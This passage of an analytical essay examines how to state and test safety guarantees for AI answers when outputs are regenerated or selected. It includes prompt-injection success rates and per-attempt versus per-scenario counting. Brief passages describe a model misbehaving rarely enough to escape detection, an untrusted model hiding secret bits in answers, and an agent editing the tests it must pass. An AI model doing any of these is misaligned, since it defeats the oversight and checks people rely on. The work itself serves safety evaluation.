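Users also treat people and machines differently, which violates the imitation theorem's fairness assumption. The same-loop baseline avoids this problem by assuming that the user would treat the person the same way as the model. The result can correctly describe how accurately the model imitates a person but still poorly predict what happens when the model replaces one.

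The same-loop baseline is still useful. If the delivered answers are much worse than the forgetful pharmacist's, the model has learned something wrong or is less competent than she is, and better training could help. If they match hers but are much worse than the real pharmacist's, training a more exact imitator won't help, and the selection process has to change. However, the realistic human process and the plain probability of harm are better standards for deciding whether to release a product.

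### Who answers for the selection?

One could object that the patient who regenerates 10,000 times is solely to blame for the result. Aloni Cohen's framework makes this idea precise: it guarantees protection only for blameless users. Its test for blame keeps the user's behaviour the same and replaces the model with one that can't be at fault. If the bad outcome still occurs, the user's behaviour is enough to cause it.

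Under the same-loop baseline, an exact imitator would never be at fault, and responsibility would fall on the selection. But the user doesn't always do the selecting. The patient who regenerates until he reads an approval chose both the number of tries and the criterion. Someone who receives a program from a coding tool may not know that the tool discarded nine earlier attempts, and she didn't write the tests used to choose among them. The tool's developer runs that selection and should answer for it. The same is true of a company that deploys an optimized prompt, since its users never saw the other candidates.

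Intent matters too. The patient who wants only a short answer without warnings unknowingly raises his risk of a mistaken approval to about one in 20,000. The same would happen with a forgetful pharmacist, so under a simple replacement test he would be as much to blame as someone who was looking for an approval, which seems harsh. Unlike a novelist who has to avoid copying, he has no reason to suspect that his preference is dangerous. The provider can test for that danger. A pharmacy should also protect patients who behave foolishly, since they are the ones who take the pills. A medical guarantee therefore can't exclude everyone who presses a button too often, as a copyright guarantee can exclude users who set out to copy.

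*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) makes a more basic legal objection to comparisons such as near access-freeness. According to a passage that Aloni Cohen quotes, someone who copied from a plaintiff can't defend himself by arguing that he would otherwise have copied the same work from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that this defence fails. If an output closely resembles a book in the training data, the user had access to the book through the model. The mathematical guarantee is useful because it makes such outputs rare, but it doesn't excuse those that occur.

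When a patient takes a double dose on an imitator's advice, it doesn't help him that the pharmacist would have made the same mistake if he had asked her 10,000 times and she had forgotten each request. The same-loop baseline can show what caused the mistake, but it doesn't make a 1% chance of dangerous advice acceptable.

Lee and colleagues explain that in US copyright law, the person who does the copying infringes directly, and others may also be liable for their part in it. Aloni Cohen notes that courts generally hold a direct infringer liable even without fault, and argues that this can be unjust when a user has no practical way to tell that an output is a copy. In the clean-room account, the provider is at fault if it failed to clean the training data, and the user if she wasn't blameless. Both can be at fault, or neither, since copying can happen by chance even when both were careful.

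It is hard to work out afterwards who was at fault, because nobody can check whether a user was blameless. In June 2025, OpenAI's offer to cover its customers' copyright liability had exceptions, including for outputs that someone had modified or combined with other companies' products. To apply such exceptions, a court may have to reconstruct how the customer made the work, including the prompts and tools they used. Aloni Cohen suggests a simpler rule, under which the provider pays if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts can settle that by examining the data, without establishing what the user was thinking.

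A similar rule for selection could make whoever runs the retries responsible for their effect. A provider that silently draws 16 answers and shows the best would be responsible for that factor of 16, an agent's developer for the agent's retries, and users for the attempts they request. This wouldn't settle every case, because a user's five attempts can be harmless on their own but dangerous when combined with a thousand hidden ones. The rule would still give the people who can see each layer of selection a reason to limit it.

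## Measuring the selection and stating the guarantee

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to promise that at most one delivered answer in 1,000 approves an unsafe dose, even if patients draw 100 independent answers and keep whichever they like. By the np limit, the chain needs at most one call in 100,000 to produce such an approval. To show this, the chain can draw single answers to randomly chosen patient questions and have a pharmacist check each one.

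If the true rate of unsafe answers is p, the chance that m independent tests all find no unsafe answer is (1 − p)^m. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/m, so m clean tests give 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/m. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the chain needs about 300,000 clean tests. If one answer fails, the chain needs about 474,000 tests to support the same limit. If the pharmacist notices only half of the unsafe answers, the limit doubles.

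Testing the complete process takes less checking. The chain could draw 100 answers to each of 3,000 questions and apply a fixed rule for choosing one. If all 3,000 chosen answers are safe, the rate of unsafe answers among those delivered is below 0.1%, with the same confidence. This takes as many calls as the single-call test, but the pharmacist checks 3,000 answers instead of 300,000. However, the result applies only to the rule tested, unlike that of the single-call test, which covers any way of choosing an answer.

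Some behaviours are too rare for either approach. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) mentions behaviours so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. A model could exploit this limitation to escape detection by misbehaving less than once in m calls. Anthropic tested whether models can control a rate this way by telling them to take a harmless action 1% of the time and drawing 4,000 samples per setting. Mythos 5.1 took the action, but less than 1% of the time, when the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making one, and never took it without such help.

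### The same average with different risks

Clean tests on random questions limit only the average rate over those questions. Two models can have the same average of 0.1% and behave very differently under selection:

| | 1% of prompts have a 10% risk, the rest none | Every prompt has a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| One call, random prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten tries, random prompt | 0.65% | 1.0% |
| Ten tries, riskiest prompt | 65% | 1.0% |

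The uneven model is slightly safer when patients regenerate answers to their own questions, because many of its failures are repeat failures for the same patient. It is far more dangerous when someone searches for risky prompts, because a search through 100 random prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one with a 10% risk.

One answer per prompt can't reveal this difference, but drawing many answers to only a few prompts can miss the prompts that fail. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 answers to each of 300 prompts and finds no failures. These 300,000 tests aren't independent. If 0.5% of all prompts failed every time, a sample of 300 would miss all of them 22% of the time, even though the average failure rate would be 500 times the limit the developer wanted to show. A sound test therefore needs one answer to each of very many prompts to estimate the average failure rate, and many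 answers to each prompt in a smaller sample to measure how much the risk varies between prompts.

Even a precise estimate for one prompt may not carry over to the next. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The number of answers sampled also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request.

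### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce the computation with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They draw answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its density ratio, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The average weight, with harmless answers counting as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate.

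For example, suppose 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of them is 10,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's rate of harmful answers is then 10% divided by 10,000, or one in 100,000. In the experiments, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it needed only 500 samples to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000.

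The estimate can be far too low if the unsafe version rarely gives the kind of harmful answer the original model gives. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well such substitutes reproduce a model's own rare answers. They drew 50 million short replies to each of 20 prompts from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, then searched them for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. In 32 of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, they found fewer than 500 examples, a rate below one in 100,000.

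The researchers then compared ways of building a substitute that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers. No method produced a faithful substitute with few model calls. System prompts and added vectors improved little beyond about 100,000 calls. Training on genuine examples matched them only after about a million, and finding each example by plain sampling takes 1/p calls on average, where p is the probability of the behaviour. Xun and colleagues didn't measure the error in estimated rates, but a less faithful substitute makes a large error more likely. Importance sampling is therefore a good way to find prompts that deserve more testing, but a low estimate supports a guarantee less strongly than many tests in which the behaviour never appears.

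### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before release and then receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast how risky the worst of the later prompts will be. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

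−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. Taking logarithms once more turns this into a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and then extend.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 gives a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, first to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then give a harmful answer about once in 2,400 calls, and ten tries on that prompt would raise the chance to at most one in 240.

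Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on automatically generated requests for dangerous information. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful text. This takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers, but it is only a proxy for the chance of any harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

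Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, so a developer who relies on it needs a wide safety margin. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

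The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, so it can estimate the worst of 90,000 more ordinary prompts but not the worst of 200 that an optimizer generated using the scores of earlier prompts. Jones and colleagues also left out attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would help a provider notice when users' requests change.

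### Reporting results by number of attempts

Some developers now publish failure rates for several numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Anthropic's card reports the chance that at least one attempt succeeds on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
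|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust of the other companies' models, at 9.2% for 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's figures are rough because they come from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, and they predate Fable 5.2.

The shape of such a curve shows how unevenly the risk is spread across scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% at 10 attempts and 99% at 100. The reported rates are lower, which suggests that some scenarios were very hard to break and others were easy.

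The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

Developers don't need a separate test for each number of attempts. If N recorded answers to a prompt include h harmful ones, the estimated chance that k independent tries include at least one harmful answer is

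1 − (N − h choose k) / (N choose k),

for any k up to N. With one harmful answer among 200, ten tries give 5%. Nobody can read off the result for 1,000 tries from 200 answers without assuming something about the rate.

### Per attempt or per scenario

A rate per attempt can differ greatly from a rate per scenario. In one test of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario, so the attacker succeeded in 0.07% of the attempts but 14% of the scenarios.

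How effective a safeguard appears also depends on whether success is counted per attempt or per scenario. In 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts each, a filter for injected instructions reduced the attack success rate per attempt from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The filter greatly helps a user who faces one attack but does little against an attacker who can try 200 times.

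The same success rate per attempt can describe very different systems. In a browser test described on its page about prompt-injection defences, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported a success rate of 1.4% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That could mean that 1.4% of the environments failed every time and the others never did. It could also mean that every attempt had the same independent 1.4% chance of success, in which case about 76% of the environments would have failed at least once.

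The unit of counting also matters when no attack succeeds. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 withstood ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios. If each attempt counts as a test, m is 1,100 and the 3/m rule gives an upper limit of 0.27% on the success rate per attempt. But if an attacker gets ten attempts at a new scenario, each scenario counts as one test, so m is 110 and the limit is 2.7%. Even this limit depends on treating the scenarios as a random sample, although Anthropic curated them, and it covers only attacks that the testers had developed against an older model.

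A test must also include every model that can answer. In the coding test without the injection filter, a separate safety filter sent about 64% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks behind the 56.87% figure came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A guarantee covering only Fable 5.1's answers would not have protected users whose requests went to Opus 4.8.

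### Counting and capping the tries

The np limit is useful only if someone can limit n. Providers, scaffolds and users can each count some of the tries, but each misses others:

| | Can count | Can cap | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Calls from each account | Regenerations per prompt or per day | Other accounts, reworded prompts, other companies' models, local copies |
| Scaffold | Its own attempts | Attempts per task | Tasks that the user restarts, extra samples that the provider draws silently |
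| User | The versions he requested | His own requests | Attempts that the software discarded before he saw an answer |

A cap of five tries per account allows 50 tries to someone with ten accounts, and a daily cap of five allows 1,825 in a year. With several models, the limits on risk add up, so the weakest model contributes most of the total. For example, five tries on a model with a rate of one in 1,000 give a limit of 0.5%, and five more on a model with a rate of one in a million add almost nothing.

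Nobody can limit how many times a person tries a model downloaded to their own computer. The developer can promise only a rate per call, which readers can multiply by the number of tries they consider plausible. The developer can't strengthen that promise later by blocking an account or adding a filter, because it doesn't control the downloaded copy.

Instead of setting a fixed cap, providers could save the first answer to each prompt and return it whenever the same text arrives, so that regenerating gives no new draw. But people regenerate because they want a different answer, and they could still get a new one by rewording the question.

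They could also look for suspicious requests and block the account. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and otherwise leads to a block with probability d. The chance that the account ever succeeds is then

p / (p + d − pd) ≤ p/d.

If p is one in a million and the provider catches 1% of failed attempts, the limit is one in 10,000, the same as with a fixed cap of 100 tries. Each new account gives the attacker a fresh chance, so ten accounts raise the limit tenfold. Anthropic similarly notes of its injection tests that repeated attempts in the real world increase the chance of detection. Detection does little to stop the patient who wants a short answer without warnings, because his requests look harmless.

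Scaffolds are in the best position to keep a full record for a single task. Their developers could log every call, including failed ones, and attach the total to the delivered output. If each layer did this, a user would learn that the software had chosen the answer from, say, 47 calls. That is more useful than multiplying the layers' maximum settings, which may give 800 for a task that needed far fewer calls. But a guarantee made in advance has to use the maximum, even if past logs are short, because nobody knows how many tries the next task will take.

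### A system that may decline to answer

Another approach limits the tries inside the system and lets it give no answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose combining k models when a developer trusts that at least s of them are safe but doesn't know which. For three models of which two are safe, each round works as follows:

1. The software picks one of the three models at random and draws an answer from it.
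2. It calculates how probable that answer is under each of the three models.
3. It accepts the answer with probability equal to the average of the two lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all three.

An answer to which three models assign probabilities of 6%, 4% and 2% passes with probability 3%/4%, or 75%. An answer that one model gives half the time can't pass if the other models never give it. If no answer passes within R rounds, the software abstains.

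The chance that a round delivers a particular answer is its average probability under the three models times its chance of passing, which is exactly the average of its two lowest probabilities. That can't exceed its average probability under the two safe models. Over R rounds, the risk is therefore at most

R · ε,

where ε is the average risk of the two safe models on that prompt. If ε is one in a million and R is 20, the limit is 20 in a million, even if the third model always tries to cause harm. The bound holds for any definition of a harmful answer, and nobody has to recognise harm when it occurs. This helps with dangers such as a hidden flaw in a program, which a reviewer might never find.

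Greater safety means more abstentions. If each round has probability Z of delivering an answer, the software abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. If the two safe models overlap by 20% (the sum, over all answers, of the lower of their two probabilities), Z is at least 10%, and 20 rounds end in abstention at most about 12% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that real language models may overlap very little, especially on long answers, because there are so many ways to phrase the same thing.

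Each time a user asks again after an abstention, the new run starts another R rounds, so m runs have the same limit as one run with mR rounds, which is m · R · ε. If the software retries until it gets an answer, the limit no longer depends on R and becomes ε/Z.

Suppose the models almost never agree on some prompt, so that Z is one in 10,000. A single run of 20 rounds abstains 99.8% of the time, and its risk is at most 20 in a million. Retrying until an answer appears takes 500 runs on average and raises the limit on the risk to 1%. A scaffold that treats an abstention as a failed attempt therefore removes the protection where the models disagree most. To keep the original bound, the software must record the abstention and pass the question to a person, though rewording the question would still start a new risk allowance.

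Risk can also build up over many answers that look harmless. Kalai and colleagues show that an untrusted model can hide at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information in each answer, or about 4.4 bits when R = 20. This limit rules out leaking a full 256-bit encryption key in one answer, but not over 59 answers.

The bound holds separately for each prompt, so searching for prompts doesn't weaken it as long as two of the three models are safe on every prompt in the search. This condition may not hold, because some attacks work on many companies' models at once. If a prompt makes all three models unsafe, their agreement offers no protection.

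### What a complete guarantee states

"Our assistant approves an unsafe dose less than once in a million answers" leaves most of what a patient needs to know unstated. The next table lists the missing details, with a possible entry for the pharmacy's assistant:

| Element | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An answer approves more than the maximum safe dose | A count of "harmful answers" depends on who judges them |
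| Unit | One patient's session | Rates per call, per delivered output and per session can differ a hundredfold |
| Maximum number of tries | 20 attempts per version, five versions | Without a maximum, any rate above zero can grow towards certainty |
| Chooser | An automatic check, then the patient | A limit that relies on a careful chooser fails with a careless one |
| Kind of retry | Independent, with no earlier attempts in the prompt | Feedback can change the rate from one attempt to the next |
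| Prompts covered | Every dosage question, under one fixed set of instructions | A limit on the average allows some prompts to be much worse |
| Human baseline | A pharmacist who answers up to five emails | The same risk can look unchanged or many times higher, depending on the comparison |

Suppose the rate is at most one in a million per call for every prompt covered. The scaffold makes up to 20 independent attempts at each version and delivers the first that passes its check. The patient asks for up to five versions. The session then involves at most 100 calls, and the limit is

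20 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴.

This holds whichever version the patient keeps, and however poor the automatic check is. The pharmacy could promise that the probability of any version in a session approving an unsafe dose is at most one in 10,000, where a session has up to five versions and each version is the first to pass the check in at most 20 independent attempts. If a session can end without an answer, the pharmacy should also say that the rate is per session, because the rate among delivered answers may be higher.

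The real pharmacist's risk over five emails is at most five in a million. The assistant's limit is one in 10,000, which is 20 times as high. The forgetful pharmacist, answering the same 100 requests, would have the same limit as the assistant. Giving a buyer both pharmacists' figures shows that the extra risk comes from the scaffold's retries.

Now suppose the one-in-a-million rate is only an average over ordinary prompts, and the developer searched 200 prompts before choosing one. By the earlier bound for prompt search, this adds a factor of 200, and the limit for the session becomes

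200 × 100 × 10⁻⁶ = 2%.

If the optimizer makes some prompts up to 50 times as likely as ordinary users do, the limit reaches 100% and rules out nothing.

The developer can avoid the factor of 200 by testing the finished prompt on new questions. To support a failure rate of one in 10,000 per session, it needs about 30,000 sessions without a failure, each run with the real scaffold and five versions. If it counts a session as a failure whenever any of the five versions is unsafe, the result holds whichever version the patient chooses. Supporting a rate of one in a million per call would take three million single-call tests without a failure. The session test is easier to grade, because the pharmacist checks at most 150,000 delivered versions, but the developer has to repeat it whenever the model, the instructions or the automatic check changes. It also limits only the average failure rate over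 patients' questions, so a guarantee for every dosage question would need further evidence.

### Cases that multiplication doesn't cover

With adaptive retries, the factor of 100 is valid only if the one-in-a-million limit holds in every context the loop can create, which single-call tests can't establish. The same problem arises when a user reads each refusal and rewrites his request to get around it. A developer can instead test complete sessions, with the same feedback and stopping rule as in real use. The 3/m rule then applies to sessions, whatever happens inside them.

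Multiplying the probability of harm per call by the number of calls also fails when no single answer is harmful. A user may collect a secret a few bits at a time, or ask for the parts of a dangerous plan in separate conversations. The harmful event has probability zero in every call, so the product is also zero. The guarantee must therefore define the event as a property of the whole session, or of all the sessions that one person can combine. A provider can test whole sessions, but it can observe a person's combined sessions only if that person stays on one account.

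The system may change during the tries. An agent can edit the tests its work must pass, and a company can train its next model on the answers that users kept. A rate measured beforehand applies to the old system, so the developer has to prevent such changes or measure again after each one.

When attackers can learn, the results of even a full-session test apply only to attackers as capable as those in the test. Gray Swan's first automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 without the injection filter in the 40 coding scenarios. The firm then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. That version succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against the same model in the same scenarios, again with 200 attempts per scenario.
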